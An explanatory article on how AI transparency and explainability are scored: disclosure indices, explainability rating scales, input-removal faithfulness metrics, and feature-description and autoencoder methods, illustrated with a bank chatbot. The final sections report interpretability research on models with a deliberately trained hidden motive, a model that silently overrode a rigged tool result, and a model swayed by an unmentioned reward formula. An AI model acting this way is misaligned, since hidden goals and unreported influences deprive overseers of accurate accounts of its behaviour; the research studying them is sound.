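Only the factual errors show that the index was unreliable by its own standards, since the other objections concern what it should measure. EleutherAI's main objection is that the FMTI measures how well a company documents a commercial product. A project that concentrated on releasing its data, model and evaluation procedures could score as low as 30, while GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model.

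The critics also object to awarding points for describing possible harms. They argue that a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The objection is fair for general warnings, but a gun company that published how often its own guns misfire would be more transparent. A bank needs the equivalent failure rates for a chatbot.

EleutherAI quotes the index team as replying that a developer who releases weights can earn points on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. In a second quoted reply, the team said a developer can earn points on user data by stating that it does not store or sell any. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance every practice someone might ask about.

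The team conceded part of the argument about bias. Its post on the results, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, acknowledges that many indicators are easier for closed models to satisfy, but notes that open developers scored higher on many of them anyway. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first edition, supports this. It reports that open developers earned 49% of the downstream points and closed developers 43%, although most of the questions that EleutherAI calls inapplicable are downstream. Bommasani and colleagues also explain that they wanted to track the model-hosting company Hugging Face over time, and scored it on BLOOM-Z as the host of BigScience. According to Lambert, one of the index's authors privately acknowledged flaws in the method but thought it better to do something about transparency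 than nothing.

Later editions addressed several of the complaints, though not necessarily because of the critique. In 2025 a developer could earn the point for energy use by explaining that only its cloud provider has the figure. The team merged questions that had counted the same topic several times, and it reported how much scores changed after companies replied. Lambert himself reviewed the new indicators. EleutherAI had asked for error bars, but the team still publishes totals without them.

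A score of 85 for BLOOM-Z is plausible. In 2024 the index replaced it with StarCoder, a model from another open collaboration involving Hugging Face. StarCoder scored 85 on the same 100 questions, based on a report its makers wrote. But the re-scoring can't show that BLOOM-Z deserved to rank far above the other models, because EleutherAI did not re-score all of them. Other developers might have gained just as much from a sympathetic scorer who knew their documents well, as AI21 Labs did the following spring.

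EleutherAI also predicted that large companies would win by hiring people to write a document for every question. The 2025 results only partly fit this prediction. IBM, a large company, came first, but the startups Writer and AI21 Labs came second and third, and Google, Amazon and Meta were in the middle.

### Scoring by machine

The 2025 edition took the FMTI team a year. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) automated similar work and scored 50 models for less than three dollars. For each topic, its program searches the web for model cards, technical reports, blog posts and other public documents. Three language models separately read what the search finds and label the disclosure as detailed, mentioned or absent. The program takes the majority label, weights it by topic and adds up the scores.

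The calculation is hard to repeat from the paper. The text describes 23 subsections, but the table of weights lists 36. The paper also doesn't give the value of a "mentioned" label, or a rule for when the three models assign three different labels.

Mamirov and colleagues place xAI among the leaders, alongside Microsoft and Anthropic, at about 80%, whereas the FMTI gives xAI 14 points and Anthropic 46. Two scales need not produce the same numbers, but xAI's relative position also changes, from level with Anthropic in the first to far behind it in the second.

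Some of the difference may reflect a real change at xAI. The FMTI scored Grok 3 in the summer of 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that xAI shared nothing about its training data, its model's risks or its efforts to reduce them. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the November 2025 documentation for a later model, Grok 4.1. That documentation covers refusals of harmful requests, resistance to attacks and potential for misuse, and includes some information about data. However, they do not list the 50 models they scored, so the 80% may not be Grok 4.1's score.

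Scores also depend on how topics are weighted. Mamirov and colleagues assign 49 of their 100 points to safety (25 for safety evaluations, 20 for critical risks such as cyberattacks, and 4 for mitigations) and 15 to data. The FMTI has 10 indicators on risks and model mitigations, and 20 on data. Suppose two hypothetical developers each earn half the points on all other topics, but Asha Labs publishes full safety reports and nothing about its data, while Birch AI publishes everything about its data and no safety reports.

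| Invented developer | Atlas | FMTI |
|---|---|---|
| Asha Labs (all safety, no data) | 49 + 0 + 18 = 67 | 10 + 0 + 35 = 45 |
| Birch AI (no safety, all data) | 0 + 15 + 18 = 33 | 0 + 20 + 35 = 55 |

Asha Labs is 34 points ahead on one scale and 10 points behind on the other, based on the same documents. A developer could score 80 in the Atlas without disclosing anything about its training data, hardware, software or energy use, because those topics are worth only 20 points together.

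Mamirov and colleagues argue that their weights expose serious gaps that equal weights would hide. On made-up facts, for example, the 50 models lost 124 of 200 possible points. But models lose more points for a gap when its topic has a higher weight, so the argument is partly circular. The weights have to suit the reader. The bank would probably prefer the Atlas, which has a separate item for made-up facts, while the FMTI would better suit a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her books.

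It is harder to tell whether the labels are correct. Mamirov and colleagues describe their pipeline as validated, but they mean that they ran it on many kinds of model. They report no comparison with human scorers and do not say how often the three language models agreed. Even high agreement would be weak evidence that the labels are correct, because all three models read the same search results and may make the same mistakes.

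The FMTI team compared its AI agent with people in a trial on six companies. The agent could run up to ten searches per indicator, only on the company's own websites and pages. The agent and the team found different amounts of evidence on about 21 indicators per company, roughly twice the number on which two human scorers disagreed about awarding a point. The agent and the team differed on 32 indicators for Alibaba.

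The agent also proposed a score of 0 or 1 for every indicator, but Wan and colleagues compared only the evidence and did not use the agent's scores in the published results. Experts had to remove findings that only looked relevant. The Atlas has no such human check, so it may sometimes give credit for text that merely resembles a disclosure.

### Comparison with safety grades

If companies that disclose more also tend to behave more safely, the FMTI ranking should resemble a ranking of companies by safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes such a ranking twice a year. Anthropic scored highest in July 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). In the 2025 FMTI, Anthropic came fourth, behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs but ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta.

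This is very weak evidence of agreement. Two unrelated rankings of the same five companies would have the same leader one time in five. The FMTI result is also for Claude 4, which was more than a year old by July 2026. Publishing safety tests makes it easier for both kinds of grader to give a company credit, so the rankings could agree even if safe conduct and openness were unrelated. IBM's lead in the FMTI comes largely from its 34 upstream points. Disclosures about data and computing power are valuable, but they are weak evidence of how safe its models are.

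## Rating scales that give a whole system one explainability grade

Disclosure indices score documents, so a developer can do well on them even if no one can explain what its system does. Rating scales instead ask a rater to judge directly how explainable a system is, usually without running any experiment on it. Such methods are common. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviews 28 published methods for evaluating AI transparency. Nine were checklists, the most common type, and five were qualitative assessments based on scenarios. The review also found persistent gaps in benchmarking and in involving the people who need the information.

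### Five ratings and an average

*AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025), published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, introduced a scale that grades a system by averaging its scores on five criteria. The rater scores each criterion from 1 (a strong no) to 5 (a strong yes), and all five count equally. The criteria are faithfulness, comprehensibility (whether a non-technical expert can understand the explanation and act on it), consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), accessibility (whether people can get an explanation without much time, expertise or computing power), and optimization clarity (whether the explanation helps engineers improve the system).

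Novack graded four kinds of model, plus a language model with an added monitor. The simplest, K-nearest neighbours (K-NN), classifies a new case by finding the stored cases most like it.

| Criterion | K-NN | Neural network | Transformer | Language model | Language model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Comprehensibility | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Consistency | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
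| Accessibility | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Optimization clarity | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Overall** | **4.8** | **3.4** | **2.6** | **3.0** | **3.8** |

Novack gives each grade a reason about one line long. The language model gets 1 for consistency, for example, because its explanations can vary widely. He does not describe an experiment behind the grades or a second rater, and he does not name any particular model that he examined.

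The categories also overlap. A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all large language models are transformers, so the same chatbot could get 3.4, 2.6 or 3.0. The grades differ largely because Novack considers different kinds of explanation, so each grade describes a way of explaining a model more than the model itself. For transformers he considers attention maps, which show how strongly the network links parts of its input, and for language models he considers the chain of thought.

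Averaging also lets the language model outrank the transformer because its explanations are easy to read and obtain, even though they are less faithful and less consistent. Novack's *Why “The AI Explained It” Isn't Good Enough* uses a later version of the scale, renamed SCORE. According to Novack, faithfulness (now "Sound") and consistency determine whether people can trust an explanation, while the other three criteria determine whether it drives decisions. The language model averages 1.5 on the two trust criteria and 4.0 on the other three, while the transformer averages 3.0 and 2.3.

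Novack argues that an unsound explanation will lower the score however readable it is, but the effect is small because each point of faithfulness changes the total by only 0.2. A system with the lowest possible faithfulness and full marks on everything else would get 4.2, more than anything in the table except K-NN.

The monitor in the last column is a K-NN model outside the chatbot that matches the chatbot's replies to similar past examples. It gets 5 for consistency because the same input always returns the same examples. That score describes only the monitor, and the chatbot's answers could still differ from one customer to the next on whether the fee is refundable. A reply's resemblance to past replies also doesn't show what caused it. Novack was a product manager at Aiceberg when he published the grades, and his work there included helping companies add explainability to their AI systems,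 so he had a professional interest in the finding that an added component raises the grade.

### Separate levels for separate groups

The engineering association IEEE took a different approach in IEEE 7001-2021, its standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. IEEE (2021) promises "measurable, testable levels of transparency" that allow objective assessment. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which covers robots and software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. The draft has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At each level, the assessor decides only whether a required property is demonstrably present.

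The levels for users and investigators show how the requirements increase. The user levels below follow the general wording in *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), and the investigator levels follow Winfield and colleagues' abbreviated version for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with scenarios | A recording of the situation before and during an accident |
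| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | The log follows a standard format and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it does in a given situation | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools for visualising the log |

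For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and level 2 requires information about the data it collects. For certifiers, the scale first requires evidence of how the maker tested the system, then a simulation at level 3, and possibly the source code at higher levels. For lawyers, the first four levels require, in order, a certified quality management system, an ethical risk assessment, a process for ethical governance and a complete audit trail.

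Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, a Wi-Fi connection and cameras for eyes. It meets levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual for parents and an interactive online guide. It meets level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It meets level 2 for certifiers (it meets a toy safety standard and its makers can show how they validated it), for lawyers (it has had an ethical risk assessment) and for investigators (it has a data log, added only because the risk assessment recommended it).

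A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling it "compliant" would be misleading. They require the five results to be listed separately. An average would hide which groups benefit. Their second example, a hospital vacuum cleaner, has planned levels of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 2.8, compared with 1.8 for RoboTED. Yet both products offer their users the same things, a manual and an interactive guide. The vacuum cleaner averages higher because of what it offers the public, certifiers, investigators and lawyers.

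The separate levels are still hard to apply. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems and interviewed 22 of them, using the draft's scenarios on content moderation and credit scoring. Each interviewee saw one scenario and one of the first three user levels, all of which the draft recommends for those scenarios. Four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions and seven didn't find it appropriate. One software engineer said he couldn't answer yes or no to whether he had met level 1, because it doesn't specify who the users are or what they need to know. Another interviewee thought a rejected applicant in the credit scenario mainly needs to know what to do next.

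The order of the levels is doubtful too. The draft states that each level is typically harder to achieve than the one before. The survey respondents agreed that level 1 was the easiest and level 5 the hardest, but half rated level 2 difficult, while about a third said the same of level 3. The respondents were mostly European designers whom the researchers reached through their own networks, and most had never used such a standard. The study is therefore better evidence that the wording is unclear than that the levels are wrong. It did not test whether two trained assessors would agree.

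### Principles and vocabularies without grades

The US standards institute NIST set out requirements for explanations without attaching a score. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should

- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation),
- make them understandable to the people they are for (meaningful),
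- correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy), and
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident (knowledge limits).

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false explanation satisfies it. Explanation accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, excludes false explanations. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer is right. They also note that explanation accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict, since a short explanation may be clear but leave out much of the process. Averaging the two would let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other.

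Phillips and colleagues describe the principles as a roadmap for future measurement. In 2021, researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy, including experiments that alter an input and check whether the output changes. They had done little work on testing knowledge limits, the fourth principle. This principle matters for the refund case because a chatbot that recognised it had no reliable answer could have sent the customer to a member of staff. Neither the Scorecard nor the IEEE user levels includes this principle.

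The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published two newer documents. *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) is a full international standard that lists the kinds of information stakeholders may need about a system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The entries range from labour practices and precluded uses to logging and the origin of data. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) is a technical specification that describes methods of explanation and when they apply. It has a clause on evaluating a system's explainability component, but neither document's table of contents lists a grading scale.

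In the March 2025 draft of the explainability document, ISO/IEC make a useful distinction between the rationale for a decision and its justification. A rationale consists of the causes that affected the decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the information had any effect. An explanation can express either. Suppose the chatbot had correctly answered that the fee is never refundable and quoted the policy. The quotation would justify the answer even if the model had ignored the policy and guessed. A system could therefore be explainable in this sense without giving anyone a faithful explanation, so a rater needs to know whether a scale rewards rationales or justifications.

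IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, recommends in its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* that chatbots like the bank's have a public information card. The card covers what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report problems. It needs at least one concrete statement in each of these four areas, so a general claim such as "we take safety seriously" is not enough. The guidelines are voluntary and produce no score. The customer could have learned from a card that she should check the refund answer and where she could complain, but not why the chatbot got it wrong.

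### Grading the bank's chatbot

Suppose an employee at the bank uses the Scorecard to grade the chatbot's explanation that section 4 of the fee policy allows refunds. The employee has only the transcript.

| Criterion | What the transcript shows | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A stated reason, but not whether section 4 affected the reply | 1 to 5 |
| Comprehensibility | One clear sentence | 5 |
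| Consistency | A single explanation | 1 to 5 |
| Accessibility | The customer only had to ask | 5 |
| Optimization clarity | A passage to check, which may have nothing to do with the fault | 1 to 5 |

The overall grade could be anything from 2.6 to 5.0. The chatbot gets 2.6, the same as Novack's transformer, even if its explanation is false, changes every time and sends the engineers to the wrong document. The employee could check consistency by asking the question fifty times, or faithfulness by removing section 4, but those would be experiments. Without them, the easiest option is to copy Novack's 3.0 for language models, which doesn't reflect anything the bank has built.

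IEEE 7001 requires less guesswork. Suppose the bank tells customers they are talking to a machine, publishes a page explaining, with examples, how the chatbot works, and logs the time and content of every question, fetched page and reply. The chatbot then reaches level 1 for the public and users, and level 2 for investigators. The levels for certifiers and lawyers depend on test records and risk assessments, which an auditor, but not a customer, could ask to see.

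The assessor has to start guessing when the standard requires reasons. User level 3 requires a function that explains what the system just did. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered this beyond the state of the art in robotics, but today's chatbots readily answer "Why did you say that?" The standard defines transparency as truthful information relevant to the causes of an action, so the section 4 explanation counts only if it is true, and the transcript doesn't show whether it is. Investigator level 4 raises a similar problem. The bank could log the model's chain of thought, but the assessor would have to decide whether that text records the reasons for the reply or merely resembles them.

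### Buying a system and comparing systems

These scales are most useful before anything has gone wrong. A bank choosing a chatbot may have no access to the model's weights and no staff who could run experiments on them. Its contract can still require level 2 for investigators, and the bank can check the log with one test conversation. After the customer's complaint, that log would show whether the search had fetched an out-of-date page. Winfield and colleagues intend the standard for setting such requirements as well as for assessing systems. In the vacuum cleaner example, the company also has to justify not aiming for higher levels. For instance, it rejects a "why" function for users because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

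Rough ratings can also support decisions that don't need precision. The Scorecard rates K-NN 1.8 points higher than a language model on average, or nine points in total across the five criteria, and few raters would reverse that order. If the bank only needs to match common questions to approved answers, that gap is a reason to consider a simpler system. The Scorecard also prompts buyers to ask about faithfulness, which they might forget to do after a fluent demonstration.

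But the bank can't use Novack's grades to choose between two chatbots, because every language model gets 3.0. Grading each product separately would require raters who agree closely, and neither Novack nor Winfield and colleagues report how often raters agree. Two one-point disagreements are enough to eliminate the Scorecard's gap between language models and transformers.

A grade like this would be even less suitable for holding a developer to account, because it is easy to raise without improving the explanations. A developer could make its chatbot give the same reason every time a customer asks about a fee. Its consistency score would rise from 1 to 5 and its overall grade from 3.0 to 3.8, even if the reason were false.

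## Experiments that alter the input or the network

The bank could remove section 4 of the fee policy and ask the question again to test whether that section influenced the refund answer. Researchers have based several scores for explanations on this idea. They compute some by altering the text a model reads and others by altering the numbers inside the network.

### Removing the words that an explanation marks

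An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers representing each word. Attention methods use the weights with which the network combines information from different words. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. These methods often give conflicting attributions for the same model and text, so researchers need a way to tell which is faithful.

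Suppose the bank has a classifier that sorts messages into complaints and questions. A customer writes, "You told me the fee was refundable and now you have kept my 30 euros", and the classifier gives the label "complaint" a probability of 0.90. An attribution method marks "kept my 30 euros" as the most important words. If they were the reason for the label, removing them should lower the probability, and it should stay high when they are the only input. Suppose the probability falls to 0.40 without the marked words and is 0.85 with only those words.

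DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turned these checks into a pair of metrics that later work has used widely. If $x$ is the text, $r$ the marked words and $y$ the label the model chose for the full text, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r) = 0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r) = 0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05.$$

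A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the marked words, which would be unexpected if its prediction relied on them.

A low comprehensiveness score does not prove that the model ignored the deleted words. If the message had also contained "I want to complain", the probability might have fallen only to 0.88 after the deletion, because that phrase alone would have been enough for the label. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, even if the classifier had used both phrases.

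An attribution method could also get excellent scores by marking the whole message. Sufficiency would be zero, and comprehensiveness would be near its maximum. DeYoung and colleagues therefore control the number of marked words. They take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words ranked by importance, calculate the metrics at each length and average the results.

The benchmark has seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer, so it can also measure how well an attribution agrees with human readers. These are the results for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative:

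| Attribution method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people but has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods, so the most plausible attribution here is not the most faithful by this measure. LIME does best on both faithfulness metrics, but it has an advantage because it calculates its scores by altering the text and recording how the output changes, which is close to what the metrics do.

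Deleting words at random (the random row) lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.058, so only about 0.13 of LIME's 0.187 is due to its choice of words. On another dataset, for checking claims against source texts, attention scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness and random deletion scored 0.034. Attention's score is therefore hardly evidence of faithfulness, though it might pass for weak evidence if reported without the random baseline.

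Other removal metrics can reverse the ranking. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared six of them in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. One measures the smallest share of words that must be deleted, in order of importance, to change the label. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranked first of four methods on this metric and last on sufficiency. The ranks were reversed for a method that scores each word by deleting only that word. A developer who could choose the metric could therefore present either method as the most faithful.

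### The unnatural-input objection

Deleting "kept my 30 euros" leaves "You told me the fee was refundable and now you have". Customers rarely send messages like that, and the classifier may never have seen one in training. Its confidence may have dropped because the deletion removed the evidence for a complaint, or because the sentence is now broken. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, think a model is unlikely to process such fragments with the same reasoning as the full text. If so, the score describes how the model treats damaged text rather than how it classified the original message.

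The random baseline only partly answers this objection. Random deletion damages the text too, but it often removes words like "the" and "now", while deletion based on an attribution tends to remove words that carry meaning. The two may disrupt the model's processing to different degrees.

One remedy is to retrain the model on texts with the marked words missing, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. If the new model performs just as well, the missing words were not essential. DeYoung and colleagues mention a method of this kind, called ROAR, but reuse the existing model for their own metrics. Retraining means testing a different model. The new classifier may learn to recognise complaints by their length, for example, and the bank would learn nothing about the old one from that. Retraining also takes too much computation for a large language model, since the method needs a new model for each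 fraction of words removed.

Zhao and Aletras propose a gentler form of removal. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they randomly set some of these to zero instead of deleting the whole word. The probability of zeroing each number depends on the word's importance score. To test comprehensiveness, they erase about 80% of the numbers for a word that scores 0.8 and about 10% for one that scores 0.1. To test sufficiency, they keep those percentages instead. With this method, researchers also don't have to decide how many words count as marked.

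They then checked how often each metric ranked a real attribution above a random one. The soft version of comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases and the ordinary version in 39.4%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. Soft removal is clearly better on this test, but random guessing would score 50% if there were no ties. Ties probably lower all four figures, because the metrics treat every negative change as zero and a tie does not count as a success. Even so, these results give little reason to trust the score of any single explanation. A customer could not type a half-erased word either, so the objection also applies to soft removal, though with less force.

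Researchers can avoid broken text by replacing words with others that fit. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, it answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The edited prompt was still ordinary text, so confusion is unlikely to explain the answer, and the test shows that the model did not need the word "vodka" to switch languages. The researchers later traced the problem to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

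Replacing a word also has a drawback. The new word brings its own associations, so the experiment compares vodka with champagne rather than with nothing. The bank would also have to choose a replacement if it wanted to know whether "I assume I'd get it back?" had made the chatbot more likely to agree. Using "Can I get it back?" tests the effect of removing the customer's assumption, while "I assume I've lost it?" tests the effect of reversing it. The second replacement could produce a much larger change.

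### When the output is a paragraph

The classifier gives one probability for one label. For a chatbot's reply, the probability is a product over all its words:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the next word (strictly, the next token) and $y_{<t}$ is everything the chatbot has written so far. An engineer with access to these probabilities can hold the reply fixed, remove the help page and calculate how likely each word would have been without it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each word has its own share of the effect. Suppose the reply was "Yes, the fee is refundable within 14 days", and three of its words gave these results:

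| Word | Probability with the page | Probability without it | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| refundable | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |

The number 14 accounts for 90% of the total fall of 3.20. The page supplied the deadline, but the promise of a refund depends on it much less. Once the reply had begun with "Yes", the word "refundable" would probably have followed anyway. The customer is complaining about the promise, so an engineer who relied on a single score for the whole reply would wrongly blame the page.

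This calculation also depends on the exact wording. Without the page, the chatbot might have written "You can get your money back", which is the same false promise. The engineer can instead generate many replies with and without the page and count how many promise a refund. If 80 out of 100 do so with the page and 70 out of 100 without it, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 replies each way, the standard error would fall to about 2. Counting does not require access to the model's probabilities, but somebody has to decide what counts as a promise.

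An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows both the strength and the fragility of such evidence. They repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. With no other instructions, it always gave one. When they added a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The comparison shows that the system prompt changed the answers, which nobody could have learned from the replies alone.

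But the result depended on small details of the prompt, and it did not appear to replicate when the researchers used the model through Anthropic's public interface. An intervention shows a causal effect under the conditions of the experiment. If the bank repeats the customer's question with a newer model or a different system prompt, the result may be clear but may not apply to the chatbot she used.

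### Scoring descriptions of internal features

Removing the help page can show that it affected the reply, but not how. For example, the model may have copied the deadline from the page, or the page's friendly tone may have made the model more likely to agree. Researchers investigate this by examining activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text.

The individual numbers in an activation usually have no simple meaning, so researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A feature might be active, or "fire", only on passages about refunds. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers use language models to write descriptions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language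 Models*, from EleutherAI, presents an open-source pipeline for writing and scoring these descriptions, with five new scoring techniques.

A common way to score a description is to test whether it predicts when the feature fires. Suppose a model has described a feature as "promises of a refund". A second model, the judge, receives this description and 100 new passages, 50 of which make the feature fire. If the judge picks out 40 of those 50 and rejects 45 of the others, the description scores 85%, compared with about 50% for a useless description.

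The choice of passages strongly affects this score. Most features fire rarely, so on ordinary text a judge who always predicted silence could be right 99.9% of the time. The example therefore uses equal numbers of passages where the feature fires and where it is silent. The silent passages also need to include near misses, such as passages in which someone refuses a refund or promises a replacement. If they are all about football, the explanation "anything about money" will score as well as "promises of a refund".

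Even a perfect score would show only when the feature fires, not whether it affects the reply, because a network can represent something without using it. To test for an effect, a researcher has to switch the feature off or strengthen it and see whether the reply changes. A developer that published accurate descriptions of a million features would have told outsiders what each feature responds to, but not why the network gave any particular answer.

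### Scoring a simplified replacement

Researchers can also judge features together, by how much of the network's behaviour they reproduce. They replace an activation with the version rebuilt from the features and let the network continue. If the features captured everything important, the network should predict the next word as well as before. The usual measure is the loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

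Researchers often report the share of the loss that the replacement recovers, compared with setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original network, 2.5 with the replacement and 12.0 with zeros. The replacement recovers 9.5 of a possible 10 points, or 95%. Almost any sensible replacement would score well on this measure, because setting an activation to zero severely damages the network. Even so, the 0.5 rise in loss means the probability of the correct next word is typically about 39% lower ($1 - e^{-0.5}$).

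In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq (2024) proposed a more revealing comparison, based on how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as badly as the altered one. He estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a whole chain of features would mean inserting several autoencoders at once, which could reduce performance further. Bushnaq also pointed out that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computing power.

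Bushnaq extrapolated these rough figures, which are about older autoencoders. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power. He also thought the autoencoders might be useful despite poor reconstruction. The same replacement could score 95% or "under a tenth", depending on the scale, and a reader who sees only the 95% would probably overestimate how much of the network researchers understand.

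Neither scale shows whether a replacement is faithful for a particular reply. The loss is averaged over a huge amount of text, so a replacement could do well overall and still fail on questions about bank fees. It could also produce the right output by a different method from the original, just as a calculator and a child who has memorised the times tables both answer 56 to seven times eight. Explaining how the replacement works would then not explain the original.

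### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder combines the two approaches, producing a readable description and scoring it by reconstruction. It consists of two language models, each starting as a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs of text. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to recover the original activation, giving $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

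$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. Whatever decided a particular reply could lie in that remainder.

A description can be false or even unreadable and still allow a good reconstruction. The two models could develop a private code, for instance by encoding information in the order of the paragraphs. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. The score fell only slightly each time, which is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

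A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain false claims about the model's input text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the reconstruction score rose. For example, the description for a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The researchers also deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, much as in a comprehensiveness test. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to identify the false claims in a single description.

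Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but not claims about what the model was "thinking", which are the ones that matter for explaining an answer. Before the main training, the verbalizer learned from summaries in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had imagined what a language model would be thinking about at each point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Some of what the verbalizer writes may therefore be a plausible account of how a model would think, rather than what this model was actually thinking.

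One of their cases closely resembles the bank's problem. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Someone reading the transcript could not tell whether the model had misread the tool's output or ignored it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own result. The researchers then used a separate method to trace the influence of individual features. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran, and that the model drew on this earlier answer more strongly than on the tool's output. If the bank's chatbot fetched the right help page and contradicted it, similar evidence could show why.

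The descriptions can also help an investigator find a cause that someone has deliberately hidden. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent tried to discover the motive without access to the training data. Most attempts failed either way, but the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of them with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

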